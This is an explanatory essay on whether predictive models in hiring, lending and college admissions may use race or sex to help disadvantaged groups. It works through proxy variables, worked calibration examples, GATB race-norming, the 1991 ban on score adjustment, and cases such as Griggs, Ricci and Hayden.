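# Using Protected Characteristics in Predictive Models to Help Disadvantaged Groups: Law and Consequences

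## How a protected characteristic changes a prediction, and what the law asks

A predictive model uses recorded facts about a person to estimate something nobody yet knows, such as whether a borrower will repay or whether a patient has cancer. Banks, employers, courts and hospitals base decisions on such estimates. Some of the facts they could give a model are protected characteristics (also called sensitive attributes), which are traits such as race, sex, age or disability that the law restricts as a basis for decisions. An aware model receives the protected characteristic when it makes a prediction, and a blind model does not.

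A model that is blind to a protected characteristic learns patterns that hold for the majority and can misjudge people for whom they do not hold. A good deal of anti-discrimination law nevertheless builds on the intuitive idea that a blind model is fairer, and the law often forbids using the characteristic even where this would help the people the law protects.

### From inputs to a decision

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) discusses "screening decisions", in which an institution picks people from a pool to serve some goal, such as a college admitting applicants on their academic potential or a judge jailing defendants on their risk of flight. These decisions involve two algorithms that people often confuse. The "trainer" uses records of past people whose outcomes are known to produce a formula. That formula, the "screener", takes a new applicant's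 inputs, such as test results or years of experience, and returns a score, such as a 70% chance of success. The institution then makes its decision based on whether the score is above or below a threshold.

For both algorithms, people choose which outcome to predict, which inputs to supply, and which past records to learn from. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that most of the danger of discrimination comes from these choices. They also point out that investigators can examine the choices and can rerun the screener with one feature of an applicant changed, which nobody can do with a human recruiter.

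One common check on a model is calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed rates. If a model is calibrated, about 10% of the people assigned a 10% risk have the outcome. A model can be well calibrated for the population as a whole but badly calibrated for one group within it.

### Proxies

Computer scientists call removing race or sex from a model's inputs "fairness through unawareness". This rarely removes the trait's influence, because other inputs, known as proxies, carry information about it. In an example from *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), an employer removes gender and ethnicity from every CV, but an applicant's location may still reveal their ethnicity.

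*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) discusses "redundant encodings" of group membership. Its example, from a newspaper report, is a credit card company that used an online tracking network. The network sorted visitors to the company's website into 66 market segments by their browsing, location and shopping, and the company used the segment to choose which card to show. A system like this can steer minority customers towards worse offers without a field for race.

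Proxies can be good enough for governments to rely on. *Awareness in Practice* (Bogen, Rieke and Ahmed, 2020) describes how federal agencies found in 2013 that Ally Financial, a car lender, had overcharged more than 230,000 minority borrowers. The agencies had no record of which borrowers belonged to a minority, so the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau estimated race from surnames and addresses, and had the lender use those estimates to send out cheques from an $80 million settlement. Some white borrowers received cheques by mistake. A model with many inputs can pick up the same kind of signal without anyone intending it.

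The harm from leaving out a protected characteristic depends on how strongly the other inputs correlate with it. *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026) compared several models, including one that left out sex, on how well each ranks members of one sex against members of the other. At first, the model without sex showed little disparity between the groups. After correlation was added between sex and the other inputs, it showed the largest gap of all the models.

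A modeler could also delete the proxies, meaning the inputs that correlate with group membership. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) calls this method "suppression". It answers the objection about correlated inputs, but it can discard useful information, because both group membership and its proxies sometimes improve predictions.

### When most of the data come from the majority

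A blind model may still treat groups differently because of proxies. It may also treat groups alike when it should not, a point Dwork and colleagues made early, in a 2012 conference paper. Suppose a minority culture steers its most talented students into science and engineering and its less talented ones into finance, while the majority does the reverse. An organisation that wants talent but knows only the majority's habits selects for finance, and so finds the right people in the majority and the wrong people in the minority. This can happen even if it selects both groups at equal rates, a condition known as statistical parity. In such a case, Dwork and colleagues write, "the errors come from *ignoring* membership" in the minority.

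This is a thought experiment with no data behind it, but the mechanism is clear enough: the same input means different things in different groups. The remedy in the paper is a rule about pairs of people. Let d(x, y) be a number between 0 and 1 for how far apart persons x and y are with respect to the task, and let M(x) be the probabilities of each decision for x. The rule is

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

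where D measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. If two applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances of acceptance may differ by at most ten percentage points. The "awareness" of the title refers to this measure of distance. A good one would place the minority's engineers close to the majority's economists, and it is hard to see how anyone could construct it without looking at the groups. Dwork and colleagues concede that justifying access to such a measure is among the most challenging parts of their framework.

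An invented example shows the same mechanism in a predictive model. An employer selects trainees using an entrance test with two results, high and low. Of 1,000 past applicants, 900 belong to the majority and 100 to the minority, and the employer knows how many in each group completed the training. It accepts anyone whose predicted chance of completing the training is at least 60%.

| Group | Test result | Applicants | Share who succeed | Blind prediction | Aware prediction |
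|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | High | 450 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Majority | Low | 450 | 40% | 44% | 40% |
| Minority | High | 20 | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| Minority | Low | 80 | 65% | 44% | 65% |

The blind model uses only the test result, so it makes the same prediction for low scorers from both groups. Of the 530 low scorers, 180 from the majority and 52 from the minority would succeed, so the model predicts a success rate of about 44% (232 out of 530). That is below the bar, so the employer rejects all 80 minority low scorers, including the 52 who would have succeeded. The aware model predicts 65% for these 80, and the employer accepts them.

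The blind model is calibrated for low scorers as a whole. It predicts that 44% will succeed, and 44% do. The error appears only when the low scorers are split by group. The majority makes up 450 of the 530 low scorers, so the average mostly reflects its success rate. The pooled rate would reach 60% only if the minority made up four in five of the low scorers, and the employer would then start to accept majority low scorers too, most of whom fail.

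Who gains and who loses depends on the number of places. If the employer can take everyone above the bar, the aware model adds 80 trainees and no majority applicant loses a place. If there are exactly 550 places, an employer using the blind model has 80 left after taking the 470 high scorers and cannot tell the low scorers apart. A random draw would give about 68 of those places to majority applicants and 12 to minority applicants, and about 35 of the 80 trainees would succeed. With the aware model, all 80 places go to minority applicants and 52 trainees succeed, but about 68 majority applicants lose places they would have had under the random draw.

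How the model uses the characteristic also matters. A high result adds 40 percentage points over a low one in the majority, but only 25 in the minority. A model can represent this difference only with an interaction term, which lets the weight of one input differ between groups. An ordinary linear regression that adds a flat amount for minority membership would predict 62% for the minority's low scorers, which is close to the actual figure, and an impossible 101% for its high scorers.

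*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of an online lender, found that adding race and gender to the risk model brought predicted default rates into line with observed rates for all groups. According to the paper, current law would not permit a lender to use such a model.

### Awareness can also hurt

Including the protected characteristic can also hurt the minority. Suppose the majority is unchanged, but minority high scorers succeed 55% of the time and minority low scorers 30%. The blind model again pools the groups and predicts about 79% for every high scorer, so the employer accepts the 20 from the minority, 11 of whom succeed. The aware model predicts 55% for those 20, so the employer rejects them. The blind model helps the minority here because the majority's higher success rate raises the pooled prediction.

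The 55% and 30% are rates of recorded success, which may differ from actual success because of label bias, an error in the outcome that a model learns to predict. A common example is using arrests to measure crime. If supervisors mark minority trainees down out of prejudice, the aware model reproduces that prejudice, and 20 applicants lose out as a result.

When the bias is in an input, however, giving the model the protected characteristic can help. Kleinberg and colleagues use the example of teachers' letters of recommendation. If teachers write weaker letters for students of one race, those students will earn better college grades than their letters suggest. A model can detect this and adjust its predictions only if it includes race. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that discarding biased inputs is often not an option, because in many settings no clean data exist. A mortgage lender that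 ignored income, assets and repayment history, for example, would have no data left to use. Adjusting for race in this way works only if the college grades themselves are sound, so the case for including race depends on which part of the data one distrusts.

### Three places to use the characteristic

The aware model in the example receives the characteristic when it makes a prediction. An institution can also use the characteristic only in training, or after prediction to set the threshold. The distinction between trainer and screener helps to tell these uses apart.

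With training-only use, race or sex is available during training but not to the finished screener. The employer might give the minority's records extra weight. If each counts nine times, so that the two groups weigh the same, the blind prediction for low scorers rises from 44% to 55%, still below the 60% bar. If each counts 23 times, the prediction just passes 60%. But the screener still treats minority and majority low scorers alike, so the employer would now accept all 530, of whom 298 would fail. Training-only use does better when the model has other inputs and can learn from the reweighted records what they indicate, but with one test and two groups it cannot replace the characteristic itself.

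Using different thresholds for each group does not change the predictions. Suppose the employer keeps the blind model and its 60% threshold for the majority, but sets a 40% threshold for the minority. The 80 minority low scorers, whose prediction is 44%, now qualify, and the employer accepts the same 550 people as with the aware model.

The two methods give different results if the minority's low scorers succeed 45% of the time instead of 65%. The blind prediction for low scorers falls only to 41%, so an employer using the lower bar still hires all 80 of them, and 44 fail. The aware model predicts 45%, and an employer using it rejects them. An aware prediction rises or falls with the evidence about a group, whereas an employer who lowers the bar has decided to accept more risk for that group or believes the predictions for it are too low. Dwork and colleagues mention a similar practice, in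 which some college admissions offices add points to the SAT scores of disadvantaged students (US law on admissions changed in 2023).

All three uses require somebody to have recorded the characteristic. Bogen and colleagues show that American rules on recording it are inconsistent. Mortgage lenders must record applicants' sex, race and ethnicity, and many large employers must collect similar data, but the law largely prohibits other consumer lenders from collecting such data. Those lenders would struggle even to check whether their blind models are calibrated for each group.

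### The legal vocabulary

American law has two main theories of discrimination (European law uses other categories). *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (2025), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, defines disparate treatment as intentional harm to someone because of race, sex or another protected trait. It defines disparate impact as disproportionate and unjustified harm to a group from a seemingly neutral policy, whatever the intent.

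The second theory goes back to the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* In the 1950s the company had confined Black workers at a North Carolina power station to its lowest-paid department. It later required a high school diploma for the other departments, and in 1965, on the day the Civil Rights Act took effect, it added two aptitude tests, which workers without a diploma could pass instead. In North Carolina, 34% of white men and 18% of Black men had diplomas. On the tests, 58% of white people and 6% of Black people passed. The company had never studied whether either requirement predicted good work. The Court held unanimously that Title VII, the part of the Act on employment, forbids "practices that are fair in form, but discriminatory in operation" unless the employer can relate them to the job.

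Congress added disparate impact to Title VII in 1991, and courts now decide these claims in stages. The claimant must first identify a specific practice and show that it causes a substantial difference between groups. Under a federal rule of thumb, a difference is substantial if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the most selected group's rate. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even if the employer does so, the claimant can still win by proving that a less discriminatory practice would serve the same need.

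In the example, the employer could face a discrimination claim with either the blind or the aware model. The blind model accepts 20% of the minority and 50% of the majority, so the minority's acceptance rate is 40% of the majority's and a claim of disparate impact can begin. The employer replies, correctly, that the test predicts success. The claimants might then propose the aware model as the better alternative, since it finds 52 more people who would succeed. But under the aware model, two applicants with the same low result get different answers because of their group, which looks like disparate treatment of the one the employer refuses. Setting different thresholds for each group raises the same objection. Using race only in training is harder to classify, because applicants with identical inputs always receive identical predictions, but the employer did consult race while building the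 formula.

The Supreme Court faced a version of this conflict in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). A city had thrown out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because too few Black and Hispanic candidates had passed, and white firefighters who had done well sued. The Court ruled for them. According to the Congressional Research Service, an employer may take a race-based step to avoid a disparate impact only if it has "a strong basis in evidence" that the impact would be unjustified, and a statistical gap alone does not meet that standard.

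Federal support for the impact theory has weakened considerably since then. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop enforcing it as far as possible. In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded in an opinion that the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the agency that enforces Title VII, are unconstitutional on this point because they push employers towards racial discrimination. In the department's view, an employer only has to show that a test is reasonable, useful or helpful to a valid business purpose. The commission has sent a proposal to withdraw the guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. But the opinion does not amend Title VII or end private and state-law claims, as the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026)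 notes, so applicants can still sue an employer that uses a blind model.

Governments must also obey the Constitution, which prohibits only intentional discrimination. A public body that deliberately sorts people by race must show that it has a compelling interest and that its means are narrowly tailored to that interest. Few policies pass this test, known as strict scrutiny, and it applies equally when the government wants to benefit a disadvantaged racial group. A public employer could not defend the aware model merely by pointing to the 80 minority applicants who gain from it.

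For sex, courts apply a somewhat easier test called intermediate scrutiny. The classification must serve an important objective and be substantially related to it. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the case that established this standard, Oklahoma allowed women to buy weak beer at 18 and men only at 21. The state argued that sex predicted drunk driving, because police had arrested about 2% of men aged 18 to 20 for it, against 0.18% of women. The rate for men was about eleven times higher, but the Court struck the law down because sex was still a very poor guide to whether any particular young man would drink and drive.

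## Employment tests: score adjustment by race and its ban in 1991

During the 1980s, American job offices adjusted aptitude test scores by race so that employers would see more Black and Hispanic applicants. Congress banned the practice in 1991. The ban is still in force, and its broad wording may cover the predictive models employers use today.

### Percentiles within racial groups

The US Employment Service, a branch of the Department of Labor, helps state job offices refer job seekers to employers. From 1947 it had a test for this purpose, the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB), which measures cognitive, perceptual and motor skills. According to the psychologist Linda Gottfredson in *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming* (1994), the offices made little use of the test before 1980, partly because researchers had checked it against performance in only a few hundred jobs.

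New statistical work then convinced the Service that the test was useful for nearly every job. But on average, Black applicants scored about one standard deviation below white applicants, and Hispanic applicants about half a standard deviation below. A typical Black applicant therefore outscored only about 16% of white applicants. An employer who hired from the top of the list would take few people from either group and, after *Griggs*, would risk a disparate-impact claim.

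From 1981 the Service therefore compared each applicant only with people of the same group. A state office turned the raw results into five scores, one for each family of jobs. It then looked up each score in a table for Black, Hispanic or "other" applicants, the last group being mostly white and Asian. An applicant from group g with raw score x received the percentile

P = F_g(x),

where F_g(x) is the share of a sample of workers from group g who scored below x. An office that ignored race would use a single F for everyone. In June 1991 the Los Angeles Times' *Adjusted Federal Employment Tests Stir Controversy* printed the percentiles for applicants who all had a raw score of 300:

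| Type of job | Black applicant | Latino applicant | White applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountants, nurses, engineers, editors | 87 | 74 | 47 |
| Machinists, cabinetmakers, toolmakers | 79 | 62 | 39 |
| Helpers in farming and manufacturing | 59 | 41 | 42 |

Latino applicants for helper jobs gained nothing from the adjustment, because the Latino sample for those jobs had scored about as well as the white sample. In another job family, a Black applicant needed a raw score of 283 to reach the 70th percentile, while a white applicant needed 327. These figures come from *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting*, a chapter of a National Academy of Sciences committee's 1989 report on the test. The offices referred applicants in order of percentile and did not tell employers which table they had used.

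This method, which critics named race-norming, amounts to using a different threshold for each group. Race is not used to calculate the original test score, only to adjust it afterwards. If scores in two groups are equally spread out, ranking applicants within their own group has the same effect as adding the gap between the two averages to every minority applicant's score.

More than 30 states had adopted the system by 1991, but few applicants knew of it. A handout told them that a score of 50 meant they had outscored 49% of people nationwide. The Academy committee favored adjusting scores but called this way of reporting them "deceptive". In Reason's *Civil Rights* (1991), the newspaper editor Robert Holland, a fierce opponent of the practice, described a laid-off shipping supervisor in Virginia whose adjusted scores led a company to shelve his application. A whistleblower gave the conversion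 tables to Holland's newspaper in 1990, and the Labor Secretary suspended the test that July.

In 1986 the Justice Department threatened to sue the Employment Service over the practice, which it said discriminated against white applicants, and the two sides agreed to stop expanding the system until the Academy had studied it. According to the National Academies' *Issues in Equity and Law*, opponents held that any racial classification by government is presumptively unconstitutional, whatever its purpose, while defenders distinguished between classifications that keep a group out and those that bring an excluded group in.

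### How well the test predicted performance, by group

Psychologists call the correlation between test scores and job performance the test's validity. It is 0 for a useless test and 1 for a perfect one. After correcting for errors in the performance measure, the committee put the GATB's average validity at 0.30, so scores accounted for about 9% of the variation in performance.

The committee compared racial groups using 72 studies, each with at least 50 Black and 50 nonminority workers, for a total of about 18,000 people. Performance was nearly always measured by a supervisor's rating. The National Academies' *Differential Validity and Differential Prediction* reports an average uncorrected correlation between test scores and performance of 0.12 for Black workers and 0.19 for nonminority workers. In a quarter of the studies, the correlation for Black workers was 0.03 or less, so the test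 gave employers almost no information about their performance. The correlations for men and women were very similar, at 0.24 and 0.25 in one large job family and 0.20 and 0.22 in another.

A lower correlation does not show whether the test rates a group too high or too low. To find out, the committee fitted a line to each group in each study:

predicted rating = a + b × test score.

If the lines for two groups coincide, a given score predicts the same rating in both. The slopes, b, differed significantly in only 2 of the 72 studies. The intercepts, a, differed significantly in 26 of the remaining 70, and in 25 of those the line for nonminority workers was higher. Black workers thus tended to receive lower ratings than nonminority workers with the same test score. A single line fitted to everyone therefore tended to over-predict Black workers' ratings, typically by 0.05 standard deviations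 for those with low scores and 0.18 for those with high scores.

This is the reverse of the trainee example in the previous section, where the blind model underrated low-scoring minority trainees. Adding race as an input to a model trained on the GATB data would have lowered its predictions for most Black applicants. Race-norming raised their scores, so its supporters could not defend it as correcting predictions that were too low.

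The finding depends on the ratings being fair. The committee cited a review of 74 studies in which white supervisors rated the average white worker above 64% of Black workers, while Black supervisors rated the average Black worker above 67% of white workers. The two sets of ratings cannot both be accurate for the same workforce. A second review, of 53 studies, found racial gaps of nearly the same size in ratings and in objective measures such as output, accidents and absences. Prejudice is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap in ratings, though it may explain some of it.

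Researchers have also disputed the statistics. The average study the committee reviewed had 87 Black and 166 nonminority workers, too few to detect a modest difference in slope. The committee acknowledged this and looked at all 72 studies together. The slope was steeper for nonminority workers in 47 of them and for Black workers in 25. For years afterwards, most specialists held that employment tests were either unbiased or slightly biased in favor of minorities. In 2010 Herman Aguinis, Steven Culpepper and Charles Pierce challenged this view by simulating more than three million combinations of sample size, test quality and true bias. They found that the standard method often misses real differences in slope and can show a difference in intercept favoring the minority where none exists.

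Measurement error is one cause of such false differences. Suppose true skill affects performance identically in both groups, with slope b, but the test measures skill imperfectly. Let ρ, the test's reliability, be the share of the variation in scores within a group that reflects true skill. The expected performance of a person from group g with score x is

bρx + b(1 − ρ)μ_g,

where μ_g is the group's average score. A high score from someone in a low-scoring group is more likely to owe something to luck, so the line for that group sits lower even though skill counts equally for everyone. Gottfredson attributes the over-prediction mostly to this effect. With a reliability of 0.8, a slope of 0.2 on the observed scores and a gap of 0.9 standard deviations between the groups, however, the lines would be only 0.045 standard deviations apart. The committee's median difference was 0.235, about five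 times as large.

### The argument for adjusting scores anyway

The committee recommended that the Employment Service keep adjusting scores. It argued that a test can be fair in one sense and unfair in another, and illustrated this with a study of 136 working carpenters. The researchers grouped them by whether they passed the test and by whether their supervisors' ratings marked them as good or poor workers.

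| | White, failed test | White, passed test | Black, failed test | Black, passed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good workers | 11 | 60 | 8 | 8 |
| Poor workers | 11 | 9 | 24 | 5 |

An employer sees only test results, so they would read this table by columns. Of the carpenters who passed, 13% of the white ones and 38% of the Black ones were poor workers, so by this measure the test was too generous to Black carpenters. A good worker would read the table by rows. An employer who relied on the test would have turned away 15% of the good white carpenters and 50% of the good Black ones.

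Both results can hold because the test is a weak predictor. Any such test rejects many capable people, and it rejects a larger share of them in a group with a lower average score. The committee noted that the same thing happens to low scorers of every race, but it thought that the weaknesses of a test should not fall most heavily on groups that past discrimination had already harmed.

One remedy the committee considered adds (1 − r²)m to each minority score, where m is the gap between the group averages and r is the test's validity. With a perfect test, r is 1 and nobody's score changes. With r at 0.3, the adjustment is 91% of the gap, which is almost the same as race-norming. The committee slightly preferred race-norming because it would be easier for job offices to carry out. It estimated that if the offices referred the top 20% of majority applicants by raw score, they would refer only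 4% of minority applicants. Ranking within groups would raise that to 20%, but lower the correlation between the ranking and job performance from 0.22 to 0.20. Allowing for over-prediction, the drop would be larger, from 0.23 to 0.18. The committee considered this loss trivial for an employer hiring one applicant in three, but not for one choosing among 10 or 20 people for each opening.

Gottfredson argues that the committee presented a political preference as a scientific finding. By the committee's standard, every unbiased but imperfect test is unfair whenever groups differ in their average scores, and only a test biased towards the lower-scoring group could count as fair. When she applied score adjustment to the carpenters, only 2 of the 16 good Black carpenters failed, but the number of poor ones who passed rose from 5 to 17, so more than half of the Black carpenters who passed were poor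 workers. Because offices refer the highest scorers first, the adjustment mainly helps the higher scorers in each minority group, while most of the people the test wrongly rejects have lower scores.

Her arithmetic and the committee's are both right. They disagree about who should bear the errors of a weak test, and the carpenter data cannot settle that. Gottfredson also argues that the committee's corrections to the validity estimate made the test look weaker than it is. This criticism matters more for policy, because a stronger test would justify a smaller adjustment under the committee's own formula.

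### The wording of the ban

The committee's reasoning appeared in the legislative history of a civil rights bill that President George H. W. Bush vetoed in 1990. According to Gottfredson, the bill's sponsors were already denying that the 1991 version was a "quota bill", and when the passage containing that reasoning became public, they agreed to outlaw score adjustment. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 included the ban and also added disparate impact to the text of Title VII.

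Section 2000e-2(l) of the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* (2011) bars employers, employment agencies and unions from adjusting scores on employment-related tests, using different cutoff scores or otherwise altering the results because of anyone's race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The ban applies "in connection with the selection or referral of applicants or candidates" for jobs and promotions.

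The text covers both race-norming and separate thresholds, and the words "otherwise alter" extend the ban to methods Congress had not thought of. It contains no exception for employers who want to correct an inaccurate test or remedy past discrimination. Before 1991, courts had allowed some adjustments. In *Kirkland v. New York State Department of Correctional Services* (1983), a federal appeals court approved a settlement that partly race-normed the results of a promotion exam, after minority employees had shown that the exam put them at a disadvantage. In 2001, another appeals court wrote that adding ten points to each Black candidate's score would be illegal under the 1991 provision.

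Judges, not Congress, created the main exception, which covers physical tests for men and women. In *Bauer v. Lynch* (2016) a federal appeals court accepted that the FBI could require 30 push-ups of male trainees and 14 of female trainees. The court reasoned that because men's and women's bodies differ, the two standards demand the same level of fitness. An employer could make a similar argument for a written test that measures the same ability differently in two racial groups, but courts have not accepted that argument.

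### What the ban means for a model

In *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (2020), the law professor Jason Bent imagines a city that promotes firefighters based on a written test and a field test, weighted equally. The city finds that only the written test predicts success well for white candidates, and only the field test does for nonwhite candidates. It wants to weight the written test at 75% for white candidates and 25% for nonwhite candidates.

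A candidate who scores 90 on the written test and 60 in the field would receive 82.5 under the formula for white candidates and 67.5 under the other. With equal weights, the score would be 75 regardless of race. The two formulas are more accurate than equal weighting, but Bent concludes that using them would violate the 1991 ban. A predictive model would represent the difference between the formulas as an interaction between race and each test result. A machine-learning system with access to race could find such interactions without anyone deciding to treat the groups differently.

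The ban applies to such a system only if its output is the result of an "employment related test". A score based on an online assessment seems to qualify. A prediction from a person's CV or work history is a less clear case, since the applicant never took a test. An employer might also argue that an aware model does not "adjust" anything, because it never produces an unadjusted score. This defense is risky because the ban also covers employers who "otherwise alter the results", and the employer would still have to answer the general prohibition on disparate treatment.

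The ban also blocks corrections that few people would call preferences. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a company that predicts performance partly from managers' ratings. If the managers are biased against women, their ratings will be much less informative about women than about men. A model that includes sex can learn this and ignore the ratings when it assesses women. A model that leaves out sex gives the ratings the same weight for everyone, so a capable woman with an unfairly low rating loses out. Including sex helps in this example because the ratings are an input. In the GATB studies the ratings were the outcome being predicted, so a model that included race would have learned any bias in them and repeated it.

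Some computer scientists have tried to avoid the legal problem by using the protected characteristic only in training, to adjust the model so that the groups' selection rates come closer together. Zachary Lipton, Alexandra Chouldechova and Julian McAuley showed in a 2018 paper, *Does Mitigating ML's Impact Disparity Require Treatment Disparity?*, that if the other inputs reveal sex completely, these methods treat men and women differently, just as a model that uses sex as an input would. If the inputs reveal sex only in part, the methods favor people who resemble the disadvantaged group, whether or not they belong to it.

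One illustration uses invented hiring data in which past employers chose people by work experience alone. In the data, women have less experience and longer hair on average. Hair length is irrelevant to the job. When the designers require more equal hiring rates, a model that isn't given applicants' sex starts to favor people with long hair.

Suppose a year of experience is worth one point and long hair is worth two. A man with eight years of experience and long hair scores 10, while a woman with nine years and short hair scores 9. She would have scored higher than him before the correction. The method raises the number of women hired, but some women lose their places to long-haired men, and women with the same experience receive different scores because of their hair.

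Lipton and colleagues proved that separate thresholds reach the same degree of equality with less loss of accuracy. With separate thresholds, employers still rank women among themselves by experience, and the man's hair does not affect the decision. But the 1991 law forbids "different cutoff scores". An employer worried about lawsuits may therefore choose the less accurate method, which also harms some of the women it was meant to help.

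### Changing a test before and after people take it

In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court relied on the ban in deciding what employers may do when a test's pass rates differ by race. New Haven, Connecticut, gave promotion exams to 118 firefighters in 2003. The pass rate on the captain exam was 64% for white candidates and 37.5% for both Black and Hispanic candidates. On the lieutenant exam, it was 58.1% for white, 31.6% for Black and 20% for Hispanic candidates. All ten people eligible for immediate promotion to lieutenant were white. The city threw out the results and, as described in the previous section, lost in court.

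The city had argued that less discriminatory alternatives were available. The written exam counted for 60% and the oral exam for 40%. With weights of 30% and 70%, the city could have considered two Black candidates for lieutenant and one for captain. The Court found no evidence that the second formula was equally valid, and added that changing the weights could well have violated the ban on altering scores by race. The city also pointed to "banding", or rounding scores and treating everyone with the same rounded score as tied. This would have made four Black candidates and one Hispanic candidate eligible. The Court said banding would have been illegal if the city had adopted it after seeing the results to raise minority scores.

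The timing mattered because the firefighters had spent months studying for exams whose rules the city had announced. The Court expressly allowed employers to consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of all races have a fair opportunity. A city that compared the two formulas beforehand, found them equally valid and chose the one with the smaller racial gap would have a much better defense than New Haven had.

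Nassau County, New York, went further in an earlier case. It had agreed in court to make its police entrance exam less of a barrier to minority applicants. According to the legal blog post *Reverse discrimination* (2010), 25,000 people took a new exam in 1994. Experts then checked each of its 25 sections for adverse impact on minorities and relevance to the job, and the county counted only nine. William Hayden and 67 other white, Latino and female applicants sued. They claimed that the county had designed the exam to benefit Black applicants and that they would have scored higher if all the sections had counted.

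The plaintiffs in *Hayden v. County of Nassau* (1999) lost. Judge Damon Keith described an exam that the county had "designed with race in mind" but had administered and scored in the same way for everyone, and Zhang's (2010) summary of the case also describes the scoring as wholly race-neutral. The appeals court found no violation of the 1991 ban because the county had not set separate cutoffs or changed anyone's score by race. It also noted that the plaintiffs had still scored higher on average than the Black applicants.

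*Hayden* is the case that comes closest to letting employers consider race when designing a model. The county dropped test sections that widened a racial gap, which is much like dropping inputs from a model, and it scored everyone by the same formula. But it chose the sections after applicants had taken the exam, though before it had computed their final scores, and *Ricci* makes that timing less safe to copy. A company that chooses among several models using past records is on firmer legal ground than one that ranks its current applicants, dislikes the racial mix and switches models.

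### Whether race-conscious design is discrimination

The law professor Pauline Kim argues that employers have more freedom to correct biased hiring models than many lawyers assume. In a 2017 article, she distinguished job applicants from New Haven's firefighters, who had relied on an announced test. Applicants have no right to any particular model, so an employer who finds a model biased and discards it takes away nothing they were entitled to. *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) extended the argument to model design in general. Designers choose the outcome to predict, the records to learn from and the inputs to use, and none of these choices has a neutral default. If a designer notices that the records include few Black workers and collects more records of them, this does not discriminate against white applicants. Kim would first ask whether a step discriminates, and only then whether the employer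 can justify it.

The opposing view is that an employer who picks one model over another because of the racial mix it produces has let race decide who gets the job, even if the model itself never uses race. Justice Scalia made a related point in his *Ricci* concurrence, writing that disparate impact law itself pushes employers towards decisions based on race. The Justice Department's 2026 opinion against the federal testing guidelines rests on a similar concern. Applied consistently, this view would make it unlawful to check a model for racial gaps and then change it to reduce them, which is hard to reconcile with what the *Ricci* majority allowed.

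Bent takes a position between the two. He reads *Ricci* as leaving room for employers to pursue racial fairness by race-neutral means, such as new weights that apply to everyone. He doubts that the ruling allows a model that uses race in its calculations to meet a fairness target, and he thinks a rejected applicant could easily sue over one. Kim's argument is strongest for the choice of data and outcomes, where the alternatives are still open, and weakest for a finished model that gives two people with identical records different scores because of race.

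Bent's employer would then need the defense of voluntary affirmative action, which the Supreme Court accepted in 1979 and 1987. The employer must show a manifest imbalance in a job from which a group had traditionally been shut out. Its plan must not unnecessarily harm other workers, and any fixed numbers must be temporary. A technology company with few women might qualify. Bent proposes extending the defense to employers whose tests of a new model show that it would produce a large gap between groups without a correction. Such an extension seems less likely since the Court ended most race-conscious college admissions in 2023, although that decision did not concern Title VII. The defense also would not help if a court treated the model's output as a test result, because the 1991 ban has no exception for affirmative action.

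The Supreme Court has since made these lawsuits easier to bring. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, sued the Ohio Department of Youth Services after it gave a promotion she wanted to a lesbian colleague and then gave her own job to a gay man. Some federal courts required majority-group plaintiffs to show "background circumstances", meaning extra evidence that their employer was the unusual kind that discriminates against the majority. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the justices unanimously rejected that requirement because Title VII protects individuals, whether they belong to a majority or a minority group. A white applicant rejected by a race-aware model now starts with the same burden of proof as a Black applicant rejected by a race-blind one.

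## College admissions: predicting grades with and without race

Congress barred employers from adjusting test scores by race in 1991, but American colleges could still consider applicants' race until 2023. In *Algorithmic Fairness* (2018), Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues use college admissions to argue that keeping an algorithm blind to race can harm the applicants its designers want to help. In their view, a college that wants a diverse class should use the same predictions as a college that cares only about grades, and those predictions should take race into account. Its preference for diversity should affect only the threshold that each group has to meet.

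### One ranking, two thresholds

Suppose a college has K places. For each applicant, it predicts the probability p that the applicant will earn good grades, given everything in the application, including race. The college values a class at V(A, n), where A is the sum of p across the class and n is the number of Black students in it. For any given n, the college prefers a higher A. Otherwise, V can reflect a strong, weak or no preference for diversity.

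The theorem is that, for some n, the best class consists of the n Black applicants with the highest predictions and the K − n white applicants with the highest predictions. The proof works by swapping applicants.

1. Fix n. Two classes with the same n can differ in value only through A.
2. Suppose a class includes a Black applicant with a prediction of 0.6 and leaves out a Black applicant with a prediction of 0.7. Swapping them changes neither K nor n, and it raises A by 0.1. The original class was therefore not the best one.
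3. The same swap works for two white applicants. The best class for this n therefore takes each group from the top down, which amounts to one threshold for Black applicants and another for white applicants.
4. The college compares the best classes for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and picks the one with the highest V.

The college's preference for diversity enters only at step 4, after the predictions and rankings are complete. The proof also shows why the predictions should include race. A college that ranks each group by a race-blind score still admits n Black and K − n white students for some n, and by steps 1 to 3, no class with that composition has a higher A than the one chosen by the race-aware ranking. So if the race-aware predictions are correct, ignoring race can make the college worse off but never better off.

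Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, prove a related result for a planner who gives each group's success a weight, ψ. The planner admits people in order of ψ × p, where p is their predicted probability of success, until the places run out. This is the same as admitting everyone whose p is at least τ/ψ, where τ is the weighted value of the last person admitted. With τ at 0.6 and weights of 1 for white and 1.2 for Black applicants, the thresholds are 60% and 50%.

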